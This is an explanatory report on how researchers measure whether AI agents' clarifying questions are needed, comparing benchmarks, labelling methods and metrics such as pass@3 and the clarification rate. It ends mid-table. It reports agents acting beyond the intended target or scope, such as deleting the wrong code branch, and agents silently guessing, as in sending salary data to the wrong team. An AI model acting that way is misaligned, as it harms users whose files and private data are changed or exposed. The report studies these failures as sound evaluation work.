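# Measuring whether clarifying questions from AI agents are necessary and useful

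## What a clarifying question is for and what can be measured about it

An AI agent is a language model that can take actions as well as write text. A program called the harness runs the model in a loop. The model proposes a step, such as opening a file or sending a message, the harness carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next step. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes coding assistants such as Claude Code and Codex this way, and agents for office work follow the same pattern. An agent's environment is the files, applications and accounts it can read and change. Many agents also have a tool for asking their user questions, and the user's reply comes back much as the contents of a file would. A clarifying question is a question that an agent asks its user to get information it needs for the task.

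Suppose a user writes "send the quarterly report to the team". The shared folder holds two quarterly reports, a full version that includes everyone's salary and a short version that leaves salaries out. The user belongs to two teams, finance and product, and wants the short version sent to the product team. The agent has four possible combinations of file and recipient, and only one is right.

If the agent asks which report and which team, gets an answer and sends the right file, the question was needed. The same question is needless if a message from that morning, which the agent can open, already settles both points. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, a set of long office and coding tasks with information taken out, list the drawbacks of asking as the interruption, the wait for a reply, and the trust a user loses in an agent that asks too much. If the agent picks a report and a team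 without asking, it makes a silent guess. Sending the full version to the product team is a wrong silent guess, and it lets the whole team read everyone's salary. If the agent happens to pick the short version and the product team, it has made a lucky silent guess, and the user, who sees the right file arrive, cannot tell whether the agent guessed or knew.

An agent that guesses what the user meant can say so. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of agents that research a topic and write up the answer, sorts their responses to incomplete queries into three kinds: answering without noticing the gap, noticing it and answering on a stated assumption, and asking. Agents that noticed a gap usually stated an assumption instead of asking. In three of the study's four conditions, those answers lost more quality than the answers of agents that hadn't noticed a gap, possibly because agents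 notice only the larger gaps. Stating an assumption lets the reader of a report object to it, but helps much less when the agent has already acted on the assumption, for example by sending an email.

### Ambiguity, missing information and permission

An ambiguous request has several reasonable readings that lead to different results. For example, "the team" is ambiguous when there are two teams. An underspecified request lacks information needed to do what the user wants. For example, "send the quarterly report" doesn't name a recipient. Each missing, ambiguous or contradictory piece of information is a gap.

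Researchers draw this line in different places. Pu and colleagues define the two terms much as above, yet they list "Send the report to the team" as a case of missing context that should prompt the questions "Which team? Email or chat?" Other groups use "underspecified" for requests with two clear readings. When the difference doesn't matter, "ambiguous" can cover both.

Whether a request is ambiguous or missing information sometimes affects how well an agent does. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used ambiguous and incomplete versions of the same 48 tasks. For example, a precise request to count the lines of a file became a request for a suitable summary (ambiguous) or a request that named the file but no deliverable (missing). Missing information lowered success more than ambiguous information did, whether the gap concerned the goal, the context or the constraints. But the agents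 never received a reply, so an agent that sensibly stopped to ask counted as unfinished. When Huang and colleagues estimated how those runs would have ended with full information, the difference narrowed for context, and for goals it reversed, with ambiguous information lowering success more. This fits Pu and colleagues' finding that a vague phrase such as "the file" often leads agents to a confident wrong assumption, while an omission may be easier to notice.

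Many requests can be read in several ways without needing a clarifying question. Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Clarify When Necessary*, point out that "She's from Boston" rarely means Boston, Georgia, so a listener can reasonably assume the dominant reading. "Who won the US Open?" is harder, because a system that names the men's champion fails a user who meant the women's singles. They argue that a system should ask only when its direct answer would be wrong and clarification would correct it. A user may also have no preference. *Position* (2026), an argument about the limits of natural language as a replacement for formal languages, distinguishes details that a speaker leaves for the listener to infer from details the speaker doesn't care about, as in a request to use any reasonable colour scheme. A system can make a wrong choice only about the first kind.

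Asking for permission differs from asking a clarifying question because the agent already has an action in mind and is checking whether it may go ahead, as in "I am about to send the short version to the product team. OK?" *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of everyday errands in simulated apps, distinguishes the two. For example, an agent that finds several recent shirt orders must ask which shirt to return, but if the user wants to hear about any price rise before a purchase, the agent knows what to buy and only needs approval. Many harnesses produce permission prompts automatically, even when the request was clear, and Ji and colleagues cite a figure from Anthropic that Claude Code users approve 93% of them. A permission prompt can still reveal that the agent guessed wrong, if the user reads it.

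Huang and colleagues count both requests for information and requests for permission in their clarification rate, the share of runs with at least one question. *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests computer-using agents with simulated users of different habits, shows how much requests for permission can affect such a rate. On tasks that required an action, agents asked something, mostly for confirmation, in 78% of the cases where the user wanted to review first, compared with 16% of the cases where the user wanted the agent to act.

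### Four tests for a question

There are four things worth checking about a clarifying question:

1. The request had a real gap.
2. The answer reduced the agent's uncertainty about what the user wanted.
3. The answer was not already available in something the agent could have read.
4. The task went better than it would have gone without the question.

The gap test covers only the request, while the availability test covers everything else the agent can access. The two tests can easily give different results, as variations on the report example show. In each variation, the agent would have guessed finance if it had not asked.

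| What happens | Real gap | Uncertainty reduced | Not already available | Task went better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent asks "Which team?", the user answers "product", and the right file goes to the right people | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The agent asks "Which team?", the user answers "you choose", and the agent picks finance | yes | no | yes | no |
| The agent asks "Which team?" and the user answers "product", but that morning's message already named product | yes | yes | no | yes |
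| The user has named the product team; the agent asks which of its two mailing lists to use, and both have the same members | no | yes | yes | no |
| The agent asks "Which team?", the user answers "product", and the agent attaches the version with the salaries | yes | yes | yes | no |

The mailing lists are the least intuitive case. The answer tells the agent something it did not know, but either list would send the file to the same people, so the missing information did not matter. The case of the morning's message is difficult for anyone who judges questions by results, because the task went better even though the user had to answer something the agent could have looked up.

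A question can pass the first three tests and still leave the user worse off. In a failure that *PersonaCUABench* describes as typical, the agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users answered 2025 or 2026. Their answers narrowed the request, but the website had data for 2024 and not for those years, and all four runs failed. When the request had its original wording, the agent asked nothing and passed.

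A further difficulty with the fourth test is that a single run cannot settle it. Judging whether the result is "better" requires comparing it with what the same agent would have done without asking, and someone has to produce that comparison.

### How a test is put together

To score a clarifying question, researchers need tasks in which they know what information is missing. They usually make these by removing information from a complete task. Chen and colleagues describe each task by its instruction, the starting state of the environment, a check for success, and the set of facts that only the user knows, which is empty in a complete task. To make one task incomplete, they change an instruction to return the Nike shirt bought on January 15 into one to return the shirt bought last week, make sure the order history contains several shirts from that week, and move the fact that the user meant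 the Nike shirt into the user's private knowledge. In another task, the agent has to attach a workout note to an email and finds two, a plan and a piece on motivation. The user's private knowledge then consists of one question, which note to attach, and its answer.

The original version of the task can serve as a control. It is fully specified, so a question about its requirements is unnecessary.

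The agent then attempts the altered task with a tool for asking questions. A simulated user answers, because having a person do so for thousands of runs would be impractical. In AppWorld-UL, the simulated user is a language model that holds the private facts. If the agent's question matches one of the stored questions, the model gives the stored answer in natural wording. Otherwise, it deflects with something like "Please decide it yourself". When the run ends, the success check compares the final state of the apps with the expected changes. Because the simulated user identifies which stored question each of the agent's questions matches, a program can also check whether the agent asked all the required ones. Keeping the two scores separate shows when an agent asked the right questions but failed the task, or completed it without asking any.

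Chen and colleagues also ran two comparisons to test whether the private facts were necessary. An agent built on GPT-5.5 completed 12.8% of the tasks when the simulated user refused to reveal anything, and 78.1% when the agent's prompt contained all the facts from the start. The facts were therefore mostly necessary, although the agent completed roughly one task in eight without learning them.

A benchmark's design limits what its scores can mean. Pu and colleagues run agents on every altered task beforehand and sort the tasks by how much the missing information changes the outcome. *EgoUseBench* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that shop or save places online while following video from the user's point of view. On its clarification tasks, the agent's first question receives the same fixed reply, whatever its wording. Chen, Yi and colleagues acknowledge that this measures whether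 an agent seeks clarification, not the quality of its question. Their success check also does not require the agent to ask a question.

Success rates in this field are often reported as pass@3, the share of tasks that an agent solves in at least one of three attempts. An agent can score well on this measure by guessing. If it chooses at random between two teams and does everything else correctly, its chance of success over three independent attempts is 1 − (1/2)³, or 87.5%. If it must also choose between two reports, there are four combinations, and the chance is still 1 − (3/4)³, or about 58%. Huang and colleagues therefore also report the share of tasks that an agent solves in all three attempts. On that measure, the same agent would succeed 12.5% of the time with two options and less than 2% of the time with four. A large gap between the two measures is a reason to suspect that chance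 decided some of the runs, although neither measure shows whether the agent asked a question.

### Why ordinary agent benchmarks miss this

Most agent benchmarks supply complete instructions because their designers want to know whether an agent can do the work. Pu and colleagues make this point about the three benchmarks they built their own tasks from. An agent with complete instructions has nothing to ask about them, so a high score on such a benchmark doesn't show how the agent would handle a request with missing information.

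When a task does leave out information the agent needs, a check on the final result cannot distinguish an agent that asked for it from one that guessed correctly, as Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) note in *HIL-BENCH*. Checking only whether the agent completed the task is worse, because wrong guesses can pass too. Ji and colleagues give the example of an agent that deletes the wrong branch of a code repository and has still "done something". They gave coding agents vague instructions for maintaining software systems and scored whether each action stayed on the intended target and within the intended scope. Depending on the agent and model, between 55.8% and 67.8% of the runs in which the agent acted included an action that missed the target or exceeded the scope.

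Lucky guesses are common enough to distort results. MediQ is a medical test in which the model is supposed to ask for missing details about a patient. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* that a mid-sized model gets roughly 60–70% of MediQ cases right from the incomplete description alone. Its final accuracy therefore overstates its skill at asking questions.

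*Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) describes a way to catch such guesses. Its experiments concern evidence that a model could have looked up with a tool, but the problem is the same. Each prompt comes with two hidden versions of the facts, which the model cannot tell apart. An answer that is right under one version is wrong under the other, so a model that guesses the same way both times must fail once. In 21 of 64 cases where the model needed evidence, it gave a definite answer without that evidence. Eleven of those answers were right by accident and ten were wrong.

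## Establishing whether the request was really ambiguous

Before researchers can call a question necessary, they have to label each test task by whether it requires one. Wrong labels distort an agent's score. An agent looks reckless if it goes straight ahead with a task that was labelled incomplete but is clear enough to carry out, and it seems to ask too much if it asks about a real gap in a task that was labelled complete.

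Benchmarks use five main methods, often in combination, to label whether a request is ambiguous. Researchers can ask people to judge requests, remove information from a complete task, run an incomplete task several times, build problems with provably missing information, or sample several of a model's interpretations and check whether they agree.

### Human annotation

The oldest method is to show people a request and ask whether it needs clarification. *ConvAI3* (2020) introduced ClariQ, a dataset of requests to dialogue systems, with annotations by crowd workers. Each request has one of four clarity levels, and a third annotator settled disagreements. Researchers must still choose which levels call for a question. *Unsupervised Question Clarity Prediction Through Retrieved Item Coherency* (2022) counted the two clearest levels as needing no question and the other two as needing one. Moving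 that cutoff by one level would relabel a whole group of requests, even though the annotators' ratings stayed the same.

For AmbigQA, a 2020 dataset of factual questions, annotators looked for every possible answer to a question and wrote a more precise question for each answer. "Who played Kelly on the Drew Carey Show?", for example, could refer to four roles. Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *CLAMBER*, combined AmbigQA with several other datasets into about 12,000 queries. They counted an AmbigQA question as ambiguous if it had several answers and as clear if it had one. Four language experts checked each label in the combined collection, and a fifth reconciled their views. If the experts still disagreed strongly after discussing a query, they discarded it. Two of the paper's authors then reviewed 400 queries and judged 92.4% of the labels correct.

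That figure probably overstates how well people agree about requests in general. The experts saw the proposed label before they judged it, which makes agreement easier, and they discarded the most contested queries. Even if the figure is accurate, a system with perfect judgement would match the labels only about 92% of the time.

*A Small Model Asks Better* (2026) studies clarifying questions in systems that look up documents before answering. Two of its authors labelled 80 queries and agreed on all but four, or 95%. Most of the queries were clear, so two people could often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. Chance agreement here is about 60%, so kappa is (0.95 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60), or 0.875, which is very high. But all four disagreements were among the 20 queries in a category of hard clear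 cases. The annotators disagreed on a fifth of that category, so their labels are least certain near the boundary between clear and ambiguous. They agreed well on what information was missing. When each of them wrote a question for each of the 20 ambiguous queries, the two versions asked about the same item and offered the same options in different words.

Agreement among annotators that a request is ambiguous doesn't show that a system should ask about it. In CLAMBER, "Tell me about the source of Nile" counts as ambiguous because a board game has that name, though few people who type it will mean the game. A request for gift ideas for one's mother also counts as ambiguous because it leaves out her interests, but a varied list would be a good answer. The annotators judge what a request could mean, and usually nobody can check what its writer wanted.

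### Removing information from a complete task

A researcher who starts from a complete task and adds flaws to it knows what the user wanted, because the original instructions state it. Elfeki and colleagues' HiL-Bench has 300 such tasks, half changes to large code repositories and half database queries. Expert annotators put three to five flaws into each task, 1,131 in all. About 42% are missing information, such as a request to count "quick pit stops" that gives no time limit. Another 36% are ambiguous requests, such as a filter for countries in the Middle East, which people define differently. The remaining 22% are contradictions, such as a request about schools in northern California that names schools in the south.

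Removing a sentence doesn't guarantee that anyone needs it. Elfeki and colleagues therefore reject any gap that fails one of seven criteria:

1. **Realism:** The gap could plausibly arise in real engineering or data work.
2. **Criticality:** A solution that ignores the gap would be wrong or unusable, and minor polishing would not fix it.
3. **Objectivity:** The gap has a single exact resolution, such as a particular separator with no spaces around it. "An appropriate separator" would not qualify.
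4. **Vast search space:** The agent cannot find the answer by guessing or by trying options within its allowed number of steps. Port 8080 and three retries fail this criterion, because experienced developers would guess them.
5. **Independence:** Resolving one gap does not reveal the answer to another.
6. **No contamination:** The agent cannot infer the answer from anything it can read, including the code, the tests and the database.
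7. **Non-contrived:** The gap grows out of the existing task and does not add a requirement that no reasonable engineer would think of.

Each task goes through five or six rounds of human review, and then two automated checks test agents with and without the missing information. The necessity check requires that at most 5% of attempts succeed when the agent cannot ask questions. The sufficiency check supplies all the answers in advance and requires at least one model to succeed in about 90% of attempts, with some leniency for tasks that current models lack the skill to complete.

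Both checks are necessary because an agent could fail without the answers if the task is too hard, and could succeed with them even if it never needed them. A task that passes both is very likely to depend on the missing information. Elfeki and colleagues also collapse the history of each code repository to keep agents from finding that information by looking up the original there.

But the necessity check applies to a whole task, which has several gaps. Suppose there are four independent gaps and the agent can do everything else. If it guesses each gap correctly 47% of the time, it gets all four right in just under 5% of attempts (0.47⁴), so the task passes. The check can therefore let through gaps that an agent would guess correctly almost half the time. Only the reviewers' judgement about the fourth criterion, that the search space is vast, rules those out. Removing one piece of information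 at a time would test each gap separately, but would take many more runs.

The sufficiency check has a similar weakness, because one model's success is weak evidence that other models can solve the same task. GPT-5.4 Pro solved only 64% of the coding tasks at pass@3, even with every answer supplied. When it fails a coding task without the answers, the missing information may not be the reason.

HiL-Bench also illustrates how much an annotator can miss by reading only the request. Elfeki and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the descriptions of the database tasks and let it ask questions, but withheld the database and the accompanying business definitions. Without them, the share of gaps its questions resolved fell from 63% to 11%. Missing and ambiguous information accounted for most of the drop, since those gaps often become apparent only when the agent finds a confusing table or an undefined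 term. The drop was smallest for contradictions, which are often in the request itself. An annotator who read only these requests would probably label many of them clear.

### Running the incomplete task several times

Instead of relying on reviewers to decide whether a gap matters, Pu and colleagues let agents attempt each incomplete task and label it by what happens. Their pipeline, LHAW, begins with a language model that reads a complete task and picks out pieces of information that could be removed. It sorts them into goals, constraints, inputs and context, and gives each piece two scores of 0, 0.5 or 1. Criticality estimates how badly the task would fail if the agent used a wrong value. Guessability estimates how easily the agent could recover the right one. The two scores combine into a priority:

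priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

The exact name of an output file, for example, has a criticality of 1 because a program will look for a file with that name, and a guessability of 0 because nothing else reveals it. Its priority is therefore 1. The name of an input file may be just as critical, but an agent could find it by listing the folder, so its guessability and priority are both 0.5. Anything with an obvious default has a guessability of 1 and a priority of 0.

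The pipeline then produces an incomplete version by deleting one or more pieces, or by replacing them with vague or generic wording. The published benchmark uses deletion of one or two pieces. These versions go to an agent, usually for three trials, and each trial ends in an end state, which records the checkpoints that the agent passed. The number of successes and the number of distinct end states determine the class:

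- **Outcome-critical:** No trial succeeds.
- **Divergent:** At least one trial succeeds, and the end states differ.
- **Benign:** At least one trial succeeds and all end states are the same, which means that every trial succeeds.
- **New task:** No trial succeeds, all trials reach the same end state, and a language model acting as judge finds that the agent did complete the shortened request.

The last class, new tasks, covers deletions that leave a clear request. If "find all users aged 18 to 34" becomes "find all users", an agent that returns everyone has fulfilled the new request, even though it fails the original check. Pu and colleagues discard these cases. In one part of the benchmark, 233 candidates yielded 146 outcome-critical, 54 divergent and 15 benign versions, and 18 new tasks.

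Whether a request is classed as a new task or as outcome-critical depends heavily on the judge. Suppose an agent sends the quarterly report to the finance team in all three trials, when the user meant the product team. All three trials fail with matching end states. The judge is instructed to reject any result that rests on an unstated assumption, so it should flag that nobody mentioned finance. If it fails to, the pipeline discards a real gap because the agent made the same mistake every time.

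In their summary of the project, Pu and colleagues describe the labels as carrying "explicit guarantees" about how missing information affects agents. Three trials are too few for that. If an agent guesses a gap correctly 30% of the time and does everything else right, it still fails all three trials with a probability of 0.7³, or 34%. The gap then looks outcome-critical although the agent can get past it by luck. The same calculation for other chances of a correct guess gives:

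| Chance of a correct guess in each trial | Fails all three (outcome-critical) | Mixed results (divergent) | Succeeds in all three (benign) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73% | 27% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 34% | 63% | 3% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 75% | 12.5% |
| 80% | 1% | 48% | 51% |

The effect on a whole benchmark can be large. If the agent can never guess the missing information in half the candidates, and guesses it 30% of the time in the other half, about a quarter of the versions labelled outcome-critical will come from the second half. With ten trials, the chance that the agent fails every time on a candidate from that second half would fall to under 3%.

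How much this error matters depends on how the label is used. If an agent guesses correctly 30% of the time, a question would usually still be worthwhile, so the label "a question was useful here" is still correct, but the stronger claim that the agent cannot succeed without one is false. For the same reason, it would be a mistake to treat only outcome-critical versions as needing a question. In a divergent version, the agent may be choosing at random between two teams.

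A more serious error occurs when the agent fails for reasons unrelated to the gap. The 233 candidates above come from 13 office tasks in TheAgentCompany, a simulated software firm. Models fully completed so few of its tasks that Pu and colleagues selected tasks on partial progress instead. None of their reference models fully completed four of the 13 tasks, even with nothing missing. If success means full completion, any incomplete version of those four would fail every trial, whatever the pipeline had deleted. The five models' pass@3 on the complete originals was 45% to 63% for versions labelled outcome-critical and 80% to 100% for those labelled benign. The label therefore partly measured task difficulty. Running the fully specified control as often as the incomplete version, and calling a gap critical only when the control reliably succeeds, would separate the effect of the gap from the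 difficulty of the task.

The labels also depend on how information is removed from the request. When details were replaced with vague wording, 76% of versions in this part of the benchmark (173 of 229) were labeled outcome-critical, compared with 63% when details were deleted. Researchers therefore shouldn't apply a label obtained with one wording to another.

### Proving that information is missing

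For some problems, we can prove mathematically whether information is missing. In *QuestBench*, Li, Kim and Wang (2025) describe a problem by its variables, their possible values, the constraints relating them, the values already known, and a target to work out. A problem is underspecified if the constraints and known values together do not determine the target.

QuestBench consists of problems that can be solved once one missing fact is supplied. The model picks a question from a list, which in some parts of the test includes the option that no question is needed. In the simplest example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the model has to work out how many are left. If *x*₀ is the number she started with and *x*₁ the number she ate, the answer is *y* = *x*₀ − *x*₁, which can't be calculated because only *x*₁ = 1 is known. Asking how many eggs she ate is useless because the problem gives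 that number, while asking how many she started with is sufficient.

Li and colleagues built problems with one missing fact in three areas. For logic puzzles, a program searched backwards from a claim and from its opposite to find sets of facts that would prove each. It looked for pairs of sets that differed in a single fact and withheld that fact, so that the claim could be decided only once that fact was known. For puzzles about stacking blocks, the program removed one fact about the starting position. For school mathematics, people translated word problems into equations, and the researchers withheld one value needed for the solution.

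Some of the block puzzles are useful controls. Their starting position is incomplete, but the shortest sequence of moves is the same however the blocks are arranged. The correct choice is therefore to ask nothing, just as there is no need to ask which of two mailing lists to use when their members are identical.

Unlike human annotation or repeated trials, a formal label holds for every solver. A stronger model cannot solve the problem about Janet's eggs any better than a weak one can. But the proof covers only the equations, which someone must first translate from the English. Li and colleagues discarded word problems that their annotators couldn't solve because of ambiguous wording, and those for which the annotators' answer differed from the original. Three annotators separately translated each remaining problem, and a program checked that every translation gave the right answer. Li and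 colleagues deliberately excluded what they call semantic ambiguity, where a request has several reasonable translations.

Everyday requests to agents often have that problem. Two people listing the variables in "Make the report suitable for the board" would produce different lists. The formal method is most useful for requests that already resemble a form with fields, such as booking a flight.

### Comparing a model's own interpretations

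Sampling doesn't require annotators or a complete original request. Researchers give the same model the same request several times, with some randomness in its output, and ask for an interpretation or a full solution each time. They group the results that mean the same thing and measure how the samples spread across the groups. For the request "send the report to the team", if "the team" is interpreted as finance in five of ten samples and as product in the other five, the uncertainty is one bit, the same as for a fair coin toss. If it is interpreted as finance in all ten, the uncertainty is zero. When the samples are programs, researchers can run them on the same inputs and compare the outputs, so that differences in style aren't counted as differences in meaning.

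The method takes little compute and can run while an agent is working, when no benchmark label exists. LHAW's divergent class also relies on disagreement, in its case between the outcomes of trials. But LHAW can check each trial against the complete task, whereas sampling alone can only compare the model's samples with each other.

Sampling a model's interpretation of a request several times can help show whether the request is ambiguous, but the main weakness of this method is confident error. If the model always assumes "the team" means finance, the samples will all agree and the request will look clear. A small sample can also hide some uncertainty. If the model chooses finance 95% of the time, all ten of ten samples will be finance about 60% of the time. Taking more samples would reveal the other interpretations in this case, but not when the model always makes the same wrong assumption.

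QuestBench offers indirect evidence of how common such confidence can be. Li and colleagues mixed complete and incomplete problems and told models to answer "not sure" when a problem lacked information. That was the correct answer for 41.8% of the block puzzles. Without examples or step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o gave it in 0.7% of cases, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking in 1.4% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 4.6%. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and a model's stated confidence is a different measure from the spread of its samples. Li and colleagues suspect that the models were guessing, and random guesses could well disagree.

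More recent models still make the kind of confident error that sampling would struggle to detect. In one HiL-Bench run, GPT-5.4's reference material stated that the production database had no "economic_resilience" column, but the model matched the user's phrase "stable economic conditions" to that column and ran the query. Elfeki and colleagues found that when the two GPT models had no way to ask questions, 76% to 88% of their reasoning failures on the database tasks came from applying wrong beliefs. They did not test whether the same wrong belief would recur across repeated runs, but if it did, the samples would agree.

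Samples can also disagree when no question is needed. A model may give five different answers to a hard calculation because it makes mistakes, or five different colour schemes when the user asked for any reasonable one. Comparing samples from different models helps with errors that only one model makes, though the models may also share an assumption. Disagreement is therefore better for finding requests to check than for deciding whether they are ambiguous.

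### Whether the need belongs to the request or to the agent

Most benchmarks label each task as needing a question or not, but the need also depends on the agent, because a capable agent may work out something that a weaker one has to ask. CLAMBER makes this dependence explicit in a category for things a model hasn't heard of. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who wants the price of a "Samsung Chromecast". A model that knows only the Google Chromecast and the Samsung Chromebook should ask which one the user means, while a model that knew of such a product could answer. To get the same label for every model, CLAMBER uses queries about invented entities that no model could know.

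LHAW seems to provide stronger evidence that the need for a question varies between agents. Thirty-one of its outcome-critical versions come from SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of repairs to real code. Without asking anything, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45% of them at pass@3, Gemini 3 Flash 39%, Gemini 3 Pro 26% and GPT-5.2 none. One could conclude that Sonnet inferred information that GPT-5.2 needed to ask for.

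The results don't quite support that conclusion. GPT-5.2 solved none of the outcome-critical versions and all of the divergent and benign ones. The definitions would produce exactly this pattern if the labels came from GPT-5.2's own trials. In that case, its score of zero would result from how the versions were selected, and it might well solve some of them in three new attempts. Sonnet could also have reached 45% with little inference. If all 31 gaps were equally easy to guess, an agent that guessed correctly in 18% of attempts would reach 45% at pass@3. To separate inference from luck, researchers would need to run more attempts per version and examine how the agent arrived at its answers.

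The labels applied better to other models on LHAW's other two benchmarks. There, the five models solved between 2% and 15% of the outcome-critical versions without asking for clarification, although they would have failed some of the office tasks anyway.

The ambiguity label can be used to judge whether a question was justified in principle or to decide whether a particular agent should ask before it acts. The first use depends only on the request and everything the agent could read. If the user wanted the product team and nothing available indicates this, the request is ambiguous for every model, and a model that chooses the product team is just lucky. If a message names the product team, a question about it is unnecessary even when a weak model overlooks the message. The second use also depends on the agent's abilities. A user is better off with a weak agent that asks about something it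 can't work out than with one that guesses wrongly, even if a better agent wouldn't have needed to ask.

Labels based on trials can also go out of date. HiL-Bench's necessity check reflects what its reference models could do in early 2026. If its reviewers applied the sixth criterion correctly, and the answer is nowhere in the agent's environment, a later model can succeed only by guessing. But if the clues were just hard to find, a later model may find them, and a question that once counted as necessary would then count as over-asking. Rerunning the necessity check on new models would reveal some of these cases, as long as someone also checked whether the models succeeded by using evidence or by guessing.

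### How removed information compares with natural gaps

People usually leave information out because they forget that the agent can't see what they see, or because they haven't yet decided what they want. Li and colleagues note that users may not know what information a model lacks or what the task requires. Deleting information with a program therefore rarely produces the same kind of omissions.

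Automatic deletion can leave wording that no user would write. In one of Pu and colleagues' examples, a request to format a spreadsheet includes an instruction to centre the values horizontally. After deletion, the instruction reads "Make sure all cell values are in their cells", which is nonsensical and makes the deletion almost obvious. An agent that asks about it may only be reacting to a strange sentence. The preceding instruction is to change the background colour of the header cells, with no colour named, which sounds much more like something a colleague might write.

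Deleting an instruction can also leave enough information in the request to infer what was deleted. In another example, the pipeline removes the instruction to use an attendance file and a list of salary rates to calculate each employee's total earnings. The request still asks for a payroll file with columns for names and total earnings. The agent is supposed to ask what to calculate, but it can largely infer this from the column heading. Repeated trials should identify a version like this as benign, provided the agent can do the task at all.

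Elfeki and colleagues' human annotators avoid the cruder problems because they cannot use visible placeholders and must make each altered task read like a real engineering ticket or data request. They can change the code or the database as well as the instructions, so that a gap appears during the work, as it might in a real project. This takes far more labour than LHAW's automatic pipeline, and reviewers can still only judge whether a gap seems realistic.

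Careful selection makes the gaps in a benchmark less like those in real requests. HiL-Bench includes only gaps that are critical, practically impossible to guess and resolved by one exact answer. Real requests also contain gaps that an experienced colleague would fill with a sensible default, gaps that slightly lower the quality of the result, and gaps for which the user has no answer ready. A benchmark that leaves these out can test whether an agent notices that it is stuck, but it is less informative about borderline cases, where people disagree about whether to ask. An agent that learns to expect three to five gaps in every task may also ask too many questions when most requests have none.

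Natural requests have the opposite weakness. AmbigQA takes its questions from Natural Questions, an existing collection, so the gaps in them were not planted, but its annotators could only list what each questioner might have meant. To compare natural and artificial gaps directly, researchers would need to collect requests that people sent to agents, find out from those people what they had wanted, and test whether agents respond to the gaps as they do to artificial ones. Pu and colleagues list validation against ambiguity selected by people as future work. Until someone makes that comparison, a good score on requests with information removed is evidence that an agent can recognise that kind of gap, but it remains unknown how often users leave such gaps.

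## Why the clarification rate alone misleads

Suppose a developer tests two agents on 100 requests, 30 ambiguous and 70 clear. Each agent asks a clarifying question on 30 requests, so both have a clarification rate of 30%. The selective agent asks on 27 of the ambiguous requests and 3 of the clear ones. The random agent picks its 30 requests at random, so on average it asks on 9 ambiguous requests and 21 clear ones.

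| | Selective agent | Random agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request, agent asks (correct) | 27 | 9 |
| Ambiguous request, agent goes ahead (miss) | 3 | 21 |
| Clear request, agent asks (false alarm) | 3 | 21 |
| Clear request, agent goes ahead (correct) | 67 | 49 |
| Clarification rate | 30% | 30% |
| Correct decisions | 94% | 58% |
| Precision | 90% | 30% |
| Recall | 90% | 30% |
| False-alarm rate | 4% | 30% |
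| Recall minus false-alarm rate | 0.86 | 0 |

Precision here is the share of the agent's questions that were about ambiguous requests, 27 out of 30 for the selective agent. Recall is the share of ambiguous requests on which the agent asked a question, also 27 out of 30. The two are equal only because the agent happened to ask as many questions as there were ambiguous requests. The false-alarm rate is the share of clear requests on which the agent asked a question, 3 out of 70.

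Youden's index is recall minus the false-alarm rate. It is 1 for an agent that always decides correctly and 0 for any agent whose decision to ask doesn't depend on the request, including one that always asks and one that never does. The share of correct decisions can differ among these agents. An agent that never asks gets all 70 clear requests right, so it makes more correct decisions than the random agent even though it misses every ambiguous request.

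All of these scores measure only whether an agent asks, so an agent that asks about the wrong thing in response to an ambiguous request still gets credit.

### What else moves the rate

If *p* is the share of requests that are ambiguous, the clarification rate is

rate = *p* × recall + (1 − *p*) × false-alarm rate

An agent's clarification rate can therefore change because the mix of requests changed. If 10% of requests are ambiguous, the selective agent asks on 13% of them. If 60% are ambiguous, it asks on 56%, even though its recall and false-alarm rate are the same. The random agent asks on 30% in both cases, so it asks more often than the selective agent on the first set and less often on the second.

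The clarification rate also depends on how questions are counted. Some benchmarks count requests for permission, which can make up most of an agent's questions. Others count a run if the agent asked at any point, which raises the rate on long tasks. An agent with a 2% chance of asking at each step will ask at least once in about 18% of ten-step runs and 64% of fifty-step runs.

Small changes to the prompt can have an even larger effect. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) told agents to rate at each step how incomplete the user's goal was, from 0 to 1, and to ask for clarification whenever the rating reached a threshold. Half of the tasks were missing a detail. On simulated household tasks, GPT-5.1's precision and recall imply that it asked in about 35% of runs with a threshold of 0.25, 26% with 0.5 and 2% with 0.75, although only the threshold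 in the prompt had changed.

### The same agents under two prompts

Researchers need to test an agent on clear and ambiguous versions of the same tasks to separate its judgement from its general tendency to ask. *Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, 2026) tested five agents this way on two sets of data-science tasks.

In 51 pairs, the ambiguous version doesn't specify clearly what the agent should predict. In one original task, the agent has to forecast hourly bike rentals, listed in a column called "count". The ambiguous version renames that column "val_1", adds an artificial column "val_2" with the same spread of values, and instructs the agent to predict the "value". In another 61 pairs, the ambiguous version doesn't specify the metric, the rule for scoring predictions. For example, one original task, about finding cacti in aerial photographs, names a metric that requires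 probabilities. The ambiguous version mentions only a standard evaluation procedure, so the agent doesn't know whether to submit probabilities or yes-or-no answers.

Before building a model, the agent could look through the data and then had to write either one question or the word NONE. The permissive prompt included only this choice. The conservative prompt also instructed the agent to ask only if it could not find the answer in the task description or data, and warned that unnecessary questions would count against it. The table shows the percentage of ambiguous tasks on which each agent asked a question (recall), the percentage of clear tasks on which it did (the false-alarm rate), and the first minus the second in percentage points.

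| Hidden information | Agent | Permissive: ambiguous / clear | Difference | Conservative: ambiguous / clear | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Gemini 3 Flash | 98% / 88% | 10 | 96% / 2% | 94 |
| Target | GPT-5.4 Nano | 100% / 98% | 2 | 51% / 8% | 43 |
| Target | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% / 100% | 0 | 67% / 2% | 65 |
| Target | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% / 51% | 47 | 94% / 0% | 94 |
| Target | GPT-5.4 | 94% / 65% | 29 | 33% / 4% | 29 |
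| Metric | Gemini 3 Flash | 95% / 95% | 0 | 16% / 5% | 11 |
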